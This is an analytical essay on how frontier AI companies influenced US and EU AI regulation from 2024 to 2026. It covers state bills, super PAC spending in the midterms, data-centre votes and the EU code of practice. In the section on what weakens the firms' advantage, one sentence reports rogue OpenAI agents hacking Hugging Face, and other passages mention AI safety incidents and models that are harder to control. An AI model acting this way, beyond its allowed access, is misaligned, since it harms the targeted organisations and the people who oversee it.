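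At the end of November, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law requiring risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. He also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

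The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different plan in which companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### Comparing the contests

The attention column below roughly ranks the cases by news coverage and by how many people outside technology policy took part in the debate, not by voters' priorities.

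| Contest | Attention | What frontier AI firms wanted | Who opposed most firms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Medium | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic hesitant; Musk in favour | Safety groups, actors and other artists | Governor vetoed it |
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Low, then medium | Google, Meta and OpenAI for preemption; Anthropic against | Governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups, musicians | Senate removed it |
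| SB 53, 2025 | Low | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI against | Safety groups | Became law without audits |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Low | Trade groups against; Anthropic critical at first | Safety groups and parents | Became law after Hochul weakened it |
| Defence bill and executive order, 2025 | Medium | Most for preemption; Anthropic against | States and members of both parties | Congress refused; Trump signed a weaker order |
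| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Low to medium | Most wanted one national standard | Safety groups, unions and consumer groups, over preemption | No House vote by mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | Medium | Anthropic wrote it | Safety groups and some state legislators | Anthropic promised to revise it |
| White House accord, 2026 | High | All six companies signed | Critics of self-regulation | Voluntary commitments |
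| Amodei's proposals, 2026 | High | Anthropic for legal limits; OpenAI for shared limits | Sacks, who opposed the plan | No law by early December |

Public attention alone does not explain these results well. If it always hurt the firms, they should have done better on SB 53 than on SB 1047, and the alarm in autumn 2026 should have led to more than a voluntary agreement.

The cases better fit a narrower claim, that publicity helped opponents stop proposals, whoever had made them. Business and its allies stopped SB 1047, while states and campaign groups stopped the moratorium and forced Anthropic to reconsider its draft. SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the accord took effect with the least trouble, and major companies could accept all three. American bills can fail in either house or be vetoed, so public attention may block a favour to companies more easily than it can impose a new duty on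 them.

Attention may also have reduced the deference to companies that Culpepper considers important. Curi describes lawmakers of both parties turning against AI executives in October. One official accused Anthropic of "hiding the ball" because Amodei did not mention safety incidents that affected government websites when he attended the September White House meeting. Anthropic said it told officials once it had finished its reviews. Officials who doubt a company's account of its own incidents have more reason to want an independent account.

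#### Divisions among the firms

Culpepper expects managers to be strongest when they agree, but the frontier AI firms often disagreed. Once Anthropic supported SB 53, OpenAI could no longer tell Newsom that the whole industry thought the bill unworkable. Anthropic's support also gave legislators a second source of technical advice, which the banks' critics mostly lacked when regulators wrote the Volcker Rule.

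Division among the firms doesn't explain every outcome. They were also split over SB 1047, which Musk openly supported, and the opponents still won. Anthropic's support was weaker in 2024 than in 2025, but the later bill was weaker too, so we can't tell from these two cases which difference mattered. On preemption, Anthropic sided with dozens of state officials who might have won without its help.

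The divisions go beyond Anthropic and its rivals. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* reports that the largest technology companies still spent far more on lobbying than OpenAI or Anthropic, and predicts that AI will widen the differences between companies. Division does not always help the firms' critics. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for limits but proposed different ones, which makes it easier for a reluctant Congress to wait.

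#### Other groups join in

Schattschneider expected the losing side to gain by bringing in more people. In the AI cases, whether this helped depended on who joined. Hollywood artists could not save SB 1047, and parents could not save the original RAISE Act. The fight over the moratorium brought in governors and attorneys general, who could speak to senators as fellow Republicans and had their own laws to defend.

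Supporters of preemption seem to have learned from that defeat. The December 2025 order called for protecting state child-safety laws, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would leave such laws in place. These protections give child-safety groups less reason to fight for California's rules on frontier models, but the response to the June 2026 draft showed that they did not win over everyone.

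### Scoring firms that ask for regulation

Dür and colleagues measured a lobbyist's success by comparing the outcome with the fallback. That is hard to do here, because a company may support a mild law to avoid a stricter one. Take a scale from 0, no AI safety law, to 100, the requirements of SB 1047, and suppose that SB 53 stands at 40. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the fallback:

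| Firm's ideal | Score if the alternative was no law | Score if the alternative was SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no law | 0 − 40 = −40 | 100 − 40 = 60 |
| 40, a transparency law | 40 − 0 = 40 | 60 − 0 = 60 |

For a company that wanted no law, SB 53 was a loss if California would otherwise have enacted nothing, but a win if the state would otherwise have enacted a strict bill like SB 1047. Enacting nothing looks like the more likely alternative for 2025, since Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047. By October 2026 Hashim thought stronger state laws were imminent, so even a federal law that imposed real duties on the firms could be a win for them if it overrode those state laws.

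Researchers also need to know what a firm wants to apply the formula. Altman called for regulation in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for more in its public essays than in its private draft. Cimino's explanation that the newer ideas were not ready is plausible, but it doesn't account for the draft's weak rules for evaluators, which did not depend on new ideas.

Sacks has a different explanation for why companies ask for rules. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the requirements "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use.

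That objection is strong against rules that apply to every developer, but much weaker against SB 53 and the federal draft of June 2026, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Safety advocates also answer that small models can be dangerous, since anyone can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

Critics on the left have a different worry about capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI riskier, but he notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when it proposed slowing it down. A slowdown that applied equally to all companies could preserve the leader's advantage. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

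But self-interest doesn't account for all of Amodei's proposals. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have little reason to let the government block its own models. Anthropic also says it delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which sets it back in a close race. The October draft is better evidence for the charge of capture than the November essay, because the draft would have made the government's power to block a model hard to use.

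### Have the firms lost ground?

On one reading, public attention has considerably weakened the firms' political power. In 2024 they could defeat a state bill on catastrophic risk. By mid-2026 three states had laws on frontier models, Congress had twice refused to override state AI laws, and a bipartisan federal bill would require audits that California had dropped a year earlier. Companies that once asked not to be regulated were competing to propose limits on themselves. Some of this change is surely a response to the AI incidents of 2026 themselves and not only to their publicity, since a company may want rules because its models have become harder to control.

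On the other reading, the firms still write the terms of their own regulation. The state laws mostly require them to publish and follow plans they write themselves. After the legislature passed the RAISE Act, Hochul removed its most restrictive provision. In September 2026, when attention was highest, the government asked companies to police themselves. Weeks later, one of them was supplying Congress with the text of a bill about its own oversight.

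The first reading describes what the firms have failed to get, since they have sought federal preemption for more than a year with the president's support and have not won it. The second reading better describes the rules in force, because none of the American laws passed by early December 2026 lets a regulator stop a frontier model solely because it judges the model too dangerous.

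## AI money and data centre votes in the 2026 US elections

In July 2025 the Senate refused to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. A month later Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs, launched with about $100 million to elect a Congress friendlier to the AI industry. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Even if public attention weakens business power, the industry may still gain influence through elections, because voters can follow a campaign closely and hear almost nothing about AI policy.

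### The crypto model

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. The Intercept (2026) names Fairshake's funders as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two crypto companies it had invested in, Coinbase and Ripple Labs. In 2024 the industry spent about $130 million rewarding friendly candidates of both parties and punishing critics. It spent about $40 million of this to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate's banking committee, and $10 million to defeat Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California. Both lost. According to The Argument, the defeats probably made many other candidates hesitant to propose rules on crypto.

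Fairshake may not deserve all the credit for Brown's defeat, because Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points on the same day and Brown could have lost even without crypto money against him. But politicians believed Fairshake was powerful. One senator, quoted in Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, said the industry had "literally" put Brown's opponent in the Senate.

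Voters could not tell from the advertisements that crypto money had funded them. Axios' *No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for* (2024) reviewed 59 that Fairshake and its affiliates ran that autumn. None mentioned cryptocurrency, and their subjects were inflation, immigration, health care and China. The technology writer Molly White described another advertisement that criticised Porter for accepting three donations of $2,900 or less from drug company executives.

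### Two AI networks

The AI industry has two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic, through a nonprofit |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
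| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Leading the Future's backers argue that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts the main donors' contributions to the network at $125 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that funds Public First's super PACs and does not have to name its donors.

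Amodei gave another $1 million to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its own money could not go to elections. Even with such a condition, a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigning.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors by late September. However, the industry was divided, and some of the money paid for campaigns against candidates whom the rest supported.

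### Advertisements that left AI out

Koltai analysed more than 300 of the networks' online video campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's donors paid for both. Public First's two arms also ran advertisements for a Democrat and a Republican in Texas without mentioning AI in either.

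Candidates were more open on their own websites. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a Republican whose site had a section on cutting regulation to keep America ahead of China in AI. American Mission's television advertisement for her listed several priorities, and the closest to this was a promise that she would "promote and advance American innovation". Donors could easily find her position on her website, but most viewers of the advertisement would have had no reason to look for it.

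This could keep AI policy quiet during a high-profile election. Voters who choose a candidate because of Trump can't punish that candidate's donors for wanting weak AI laws if they don't know who the donors are. But the political consultant Matthew Erickson gave Axios a simpler explanation of the crypto advertisements. He said industries pay for them to help allies win, not to persuade voters about legislation. Prices and immigration move more votes than crypto, so even a group with nothing to hide would advertise about them.

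Public First's advertisements support Erickson's explanation. They also avoided the subject of AI, even though most Americans want the stricter rules that Public First supports. But Leading the Future concealed more than its interest in AI, according to a complaint described in Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Its two arms had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies, which registered on the same day and listed mail centres as their addresses. This made it hard to tell who produced the advertisements.

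Opponents of the AI donors did make the industry an issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, at an estimated cost of $60 million. One in North Carolina attacked a Republican for having an AI super PAC's support. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech.

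Tech Oversight campaigns against the largest technology companies and had reason to make the trend look strong. But an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) also found that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements mentioning data centres, which both parties ran.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

The networks' most expensive fight was the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan in June 2026. Months before the vote, Leading the Future named Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, as its first target. Think Big then attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration agency ICE. *The Influence Machine* points out that a co-founder of Palantir was one of the network's backers.

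Reports of the total spending on Bores range from about $21 million to $27 million, mostly because they include different groups:

- Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks together.
- Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in his favour, which makes about $23 million.
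- Fortune (2026) reports $8 million against him and $19 million for him, or $27 million, because it includes every super PAC that favoured AI safety rules.

The first two totals may differ by $2 million because they cover different dates or filings. In all three counts, more money supported Bores than opposed him.

Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI agenda in Congress, so Leading the Future had at most helped one supporter of AI regulation defeat another. Public First had spent more than Leading the Future, but Bores, the candidate it backed, still lost.

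The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the backlash had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Both men had an interest in saying this, but it fits Schattschneider's advice that the stronger side should keep a fight private. Leading the Future had turned a local primary into national news about AI. An article republished by Encode cites a person familiar with the network's strategy who thought the network was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way.

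### Less money in the general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, then held back in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million, according to the summary of Sledge's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

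Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and unwanted AI products. If he was right, rising public attention had made open campaigning less useful to the industry, as Culpepper would expect. But Fairshake had also spent small sums on many safe seats to reward its allies, so Leading the Future may just have been copying Fairshake.

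The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Across the whole election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. In October, before the general election, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, although OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors.

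Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Party probably mattered more than where the money came from, so these losses don't show that voters were punishing AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, so Republicans in close races were likely to lose whoever paid for their advertisements. Public First's Republicans did badly too, even though their backers wanted the stricter rules that most voters favour.

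### Why win rates mislead

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake said that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races that Fairshake's candidates were already expected to win from the competitive ones, and got a slightly different total:

| Type of race | Races | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was the favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
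| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to losing campaigns.

A super PAC can raise its win rate by spending on candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, found 26 seats where crypto groups had spent about $150,000 per seat. If Fairshake had spent the same amount on each of another 100 certain winners, its candidates would have won 184 of 192 races, or 96%. This would have cost $15 million without changing any results.

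The 56% is more informative, but it doesn't measure influence either. If a candidate would have won 46% of the vote without the money and loses with 49%, the race counts as a failure even though the money added three points. The figure also includes wins that would have happened without the money. Fairshake chose which races to enter, and it may have been good at spotting likely winners.

Experiments avoid this problem. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on whom Americans choose in general elections. Most voters already know which party they prefer. They found more evidence of persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can rely less on party labels. That may be why crypto money did better in the 2026 primaries than in general elections. Of the $48.5 million that the industry's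 super PACs spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners. Fairshake lost three out of four competitive general election races.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters also decided directly on data centres. Political Wire quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures to restrict them in 10 states on 3 November. The industry lost 40 of them. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, cites 45 measures, and McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counts 47, including votes from earlier in the year. The industry won exactly one measure in each of these counts too.

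The measures were mainly in small and rural communities and passed by wide margins, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities*. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports concerns about electricity costs and local control. Communities were probably more likely to hold a vote if many residents already opposed data centres, so the result of 40 out of 41 may overstate opposition elsewhere.

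#### The one win

A data centre project in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, is a very small-scale example of quiet politics. In July 2025 the mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with Applied Digital, the company that wanted to build the data centre. Residents heard about the project in August, and the city council approved it in September.

Michael Swartz, a software developer, and some of his neighbours responded by proposing an amendment to the town's charter. It would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). It would not have affected the data centre already under way. Of the 430 people who voted, 325 rejected it.

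The mayor opposed the amendment and has said the vote was not simply a referendum on data centres. The regional chamber of commerce and a group of residents paid for leaflets against the amendment, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Swartz also complained that the ballot summary made the proposal sound more burdensome than it was. The industry's only victory was therefore over how the town would review future projects, and local allies helped to win it.

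#### What the industry spent

Nobody seems to have published how much companies spent in total on the data centre votes. Business won Proposition 22 only after a very expensive campaign. If companies hardly campaigned in these towns, the results show what voters wanted without much persuasion from business, but they don't show that an expensive campaign would have failed.

Rogelberg describes how OpenAI and other companies are now trying to change voters' minds about data centres by rebranding their construction plans and promising benefits to local communities. In the model described earlier, a firm gains most on a noisy issue by changing public opinion. Doing so could help these companies build data centres, but neither the votes nor the promises affect the rules on model safety.

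### What fear might do

Election results can't show how many politicians kept quiet to avoid becoming a target. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million attacking Bores, or roughly $15,000 per member of Congress if the attack was meant as a warning to all 535. Fear of being targeted should work best on issues that get little public attention, where a legislator who drops a bill will lose few votes.

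There is some evidence that AI money intimidates politicians. *The Influence Machine* repeats a report that members of Congress were being advised not to support AI safety rules, and that Leading the Future wanted to "make an example" of Bores. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a similar judgement that it would often be "easier to say nothing". These accounts are second-hand, and the industry's opponents have a reason to stress its power to intimidate.

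Brown's career offers better evidence, although it concerns crypto. After losing in 2024, he ran for Ohio's other Senate seat, and Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reported that he had softened his position on the industry. Even so, crypto groups again spent heavily against him in 2026, but he won. Estimates of their spending range from $40 million, in Grigera Naón's *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (2026), to White's $64 million.

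Other Democrats had not given in to the crypto industry even before his victory. In May 2026, nine of the eleven Democrats on the Senate's banking committee voted against a bill that the industry supported. Some may have been more cautious in private, and the two who voted for the bill may simply have liked it.

White thinks lawmakers will fear Fairshake less after its defeats. The lesson for AI is less clear. Lasher supported the same law as Bores and won, so a legislator might conclude that voting for AI rules is safe but being known for writing them is risky. But in Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

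Researchers could test whether fear of Leading the Future kept legislators from sponsoring AI bills by comparing who sponsored such bills before and after the group named Bores as its target. If it did, sponsorship should have fallen most among legislators who expected a serious primary challenge.

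## Whether technical complexity keeps AI rules quiet

Few American voters ranked AI safety among their main concerns in 2026. Even if many more did, frontier AI firms might keep much of their influence, because voters can demand a law without being able to judge what is in it. This argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can write or judge a good rule on frontier safety without specialist knowledge.
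2. The firms hold most of that knowledge.
3. The officials who write the rules therefore depend on the firms.
4. Voters and reporters will not follow the details closely enough to correct the result.

If all four are true, AI safety belongs to what Gormley called operating room politics. AI firms could then expect to do well once officials start to work out the details of the rules, as banks did with parts of the Volcker Rule.

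### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU's AI code of practice, a process that began in September 2024 and involved about 1,000 participants. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people who praised the process as inclusive still saw its speed and the technical knowledge it required as barriers.

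Access was also unequal. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, model developers had their own workshops with the experts in charge. About 350 other organisations attended crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were possible. Google, however, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Both complaints could be accurate, because the developers were few but had more direct access.

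Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that developers' assessment of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" be made optional, and the third draft made it optional. The draft also softened a duty to check the copyright status of other companies' datasets into "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act were already worried in March 2025 that the Commission was giving in to American companies and the Trump administration.

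These concessions support the argument from complexity less than they seem to. Outsiders can understand discrimination and copyright more easily than the loss of human control over a model, yet loss of control stayed on the list of risks that developers must assess. One participant said that companies had resisted outside evaluation much less than the copyright rules. Signatories to the final code of July 2025 are told to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. If the firms' influence came mainly from officials' dependence on technical advice, the firms should have gained most on the most technical subjects. They may have cared more about copyright because it affects the data they need.

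*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) points to a source of influence that requires no technical expertise. Some EU officials had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed it, so a company could gain concessions by threatening not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Amazon, Google and Microsoft did sign, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025).

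Now that officials have to enforce the rules, their dependence on the firms for information is clearer. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and whether these had affected the EU.

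Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter whose signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company used or how a model performed in tests.

### Technical standards and the 2026 delay

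The AI Act also relies on technical standards for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows an officially recognised standard. These standards show what happens when a legislature hands difficult questions to experts, though they don't cover frontier models as such.

A committee called JTC 21, run by two private European standards bodies, writes the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. It does not publish a list of members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched social media for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who said they took part. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55%. Academia and think tanks accounted for 23 people and civil society for 13. Members who advertise their work online may differ from the rest. More than half of the company representatives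 worked for European firms, but a multinational can join several countries' delegations through its local branches. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points and later realising that they all had the same manager.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said companies also have an advantage because drafting often starts with an empty page. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first text. It can do this without secret knowledge, as long as it has a finished document and nobody else does.

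The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials observe the committee but do not draft the standards. About a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, and the Commission can refuse to recognise a standard. The Commission had also said that it holds no documents showing which organisations the experts work for. The Ombudsman found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission can therefore use its own experts to judge the text, which weakens the third premise, but officials may not know whose interests shaped the text.

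The technical standards supporting the EU AI Act were late. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, academics urged the Commission to use the delay to write its own specifications more openly. Lawmakers postponed the first group of high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) reports that the agreement reached in May cited companies' need for supporting standards and time to prepare.

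Two trade associations had asked for high-risk duties to wait until at least 12 months after the standards became available, and Meta had asked for a pause of the whole Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares such requests with the Commission's proposal. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) examines eight changes, including some to data protection law, and finds that seven closely match what industry asked for.

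However, a match between a request and a law shows only preference attainment. The standards were unfinished, so lawmakers might have postponed the duties without any lobbying. For the eighth change, on automated decisions, the two groups thought insurers had mattered more than technology firms. Their comparison also covers the proposal, not the final law, which gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement and added new bans, including one on apps that make fake nude images of people. Voters need no technical knowledge to object to such apps, and lawmakers banned them in the same law that postponed the technical duties.

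### Rules that firms write for themselves

A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The EU's code and California's SB 53 both require one, but each developer writes its own. In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Outsiders could read the change and criticise it, but OpenAI did not need their consent.

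The EU code requires a developer's framework to name who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties partly by comparing them with best practice in other safety-critical industries, so some of the relevant knowledge comes from outside AI companies. Judging a test for deception requires an understanding of neural networks, but an official without it can still tell whether anyone at a company has the authority to stop a release.

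The firms' control of access matters more for tests of the models themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. These terms give outsiders knowledge that only employees would otherwise have, but each company chose its evaluators and kept some control over what the public can read.

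Under the White House accord, minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It is too early to say who will shape them. If they largely repeat the firms' existing frameworks even though the accord was front-page news, that would support the argument that technical complexity keeps AI rules quiet.

### What interviews and lobbying records show

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way industry influences policy, 13 mentioned advocacy, and nine mentioned information management. If those experts were right, firms gain at least as much by influencing which questions officials ask as by controlling the answers. However, these are informed opinions, and most of the laws on frontier models came after the interviews.

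*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles of what they classify as capture, meaning industry influence that turns regulation to the industry's benefit. They stress that this does not measure how much capture occurs. Their review of earlier research is more relevant to the premise about reporters. In one analysis of the *New York Times*, 67% of quotations came from technology company representatives and 6% from civil society. Reporters tended to describe people from industry as experts and their critics as sceptics, which is the deference Culpepper describes.

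Lobbying records show who is spending but reveal little about what the money achieves. Eight large technology companies spent $71 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, according to *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculate that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025.

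American companies must report the subjects they lobby on, but they can list many together. Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* cites a report from late 2024 showing that Microsoft paid a lobbying firm $60,000 for work on AI, cloud computing, privacy, government surveillance and other matters. The report doesn't show which subject mattered most or which legislators the lobbyists met. Even a search for "safety" returns lobbying on both children's online safety and the control of dangerous models. Spending totals are an especially poor guide to influence over technical rules, because suggesting a new definition to a congressional aide costs very little.

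### What can weaken the firms' advantage

Technical knowledge does not stay inside companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, uses its own staff to test frontier models, and a panel of independent scientists advises the EU. Employees also leave and talk. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten to take away former employees' shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. The story depended on documents from insiders, but readers could understand it without technical knowledge.

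Rival firms can also supply expertise, as Anthropic did when it supported SB 53. But competitors don't always contradict one another. Google and Microsoft compete to sell AI, yet they used the same wording in their requests on discrimination in the EU code.

The fourth premise may overstate how much voters need to understand, since they can notice a failure without understanding the rule meant to prevent it. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents that made headlines worldwide. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, referred to a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents. Headlines about a hack can lead officials to ask harder questions, but they come after the damage and don't show officials what a good safety test looks like.

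Culpepper thinks populist attacks on expertise also threaten business, because companies lose one of their most valuable resources if politicians stop deferring to experts. He quotes the British Conservative Michael Gove, who said during the Brexit campaign that people "have had enough of experts". The same distrust can also hurt companies' critics, because independent evaluators and academics are experts too. Culpepper adds that populist parties in office are as willing as others to make private deals with business. The Trump administration's accord with six AI companies fits that observation.

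### Leicht's case for keeping frontier safety quiet

Many campaigners want voters to care more about AI safety. In *Seductive Salience*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that this could make the rules worse.

He expects voters to learn that AI is important without learning what it does. Few people will credit AI for slightly faster economic growth, but everyone will notice layoffs. Some of the worst risks, such as the misuse of AI in biology, may give no clear warning. Politicians will therefore connect AI to complaints that voters already have, about jobs, large companies or Trump. Support for an AI law would rise and fall with the economy and the news, regardless of the law's merits.

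Leicht accepts this volatility for some subjects. Congress would never pass large-scale redistribution in response to job losses without strong public pressure. Public attention also works well for blocking proposals. The opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws had little in common, but they only had to agree on opposing it.

He thinks frontier safety is different because a rule that is nearly right can do harm. Heavy-handed limits on releases, for example, could lead companies to use their strongest models only internally, where the public would have less influence over them. As a warning, he cites a proposal by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whom safety advocates had courted. He calls it incoherent and gives it almost no chance of passing. He would rather see industry and safety groups spend their political money to keep politicians off the subject while the two sides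 look for a compromise.

Leicht asks for a quiet period that lasts at least until the next presidential election approaches. The obvious objection is that this deliberately delays the public's say. Leicht takes the objection seriously and replies that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, after which voters can judge what they did.

Voters can judge that record only if they can see it. They could read a finished law, but they would struggle to find out who had proposed a weak definition in it. Even the Commission has no record of whom the experts on the European standards committee work for. Leicht also assumes that the two sides are fairly evenly matched, because advocates of regulation are now well funded and have good contacts in Washington. But civil society groups in Brussels often relied on one or two people to follow the whole code of practice.

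A second objection is that firms have no reason to compromise while the public isn't paying attention. Leicht answers that they should fear much harsher rules once the public gets involved. Swiss governments facing a similar threat offered the left milder versions of its initiatives. But the threat works only if companies believe that attention will come, and paying politicians to avoid the subject makes that harder to believe.

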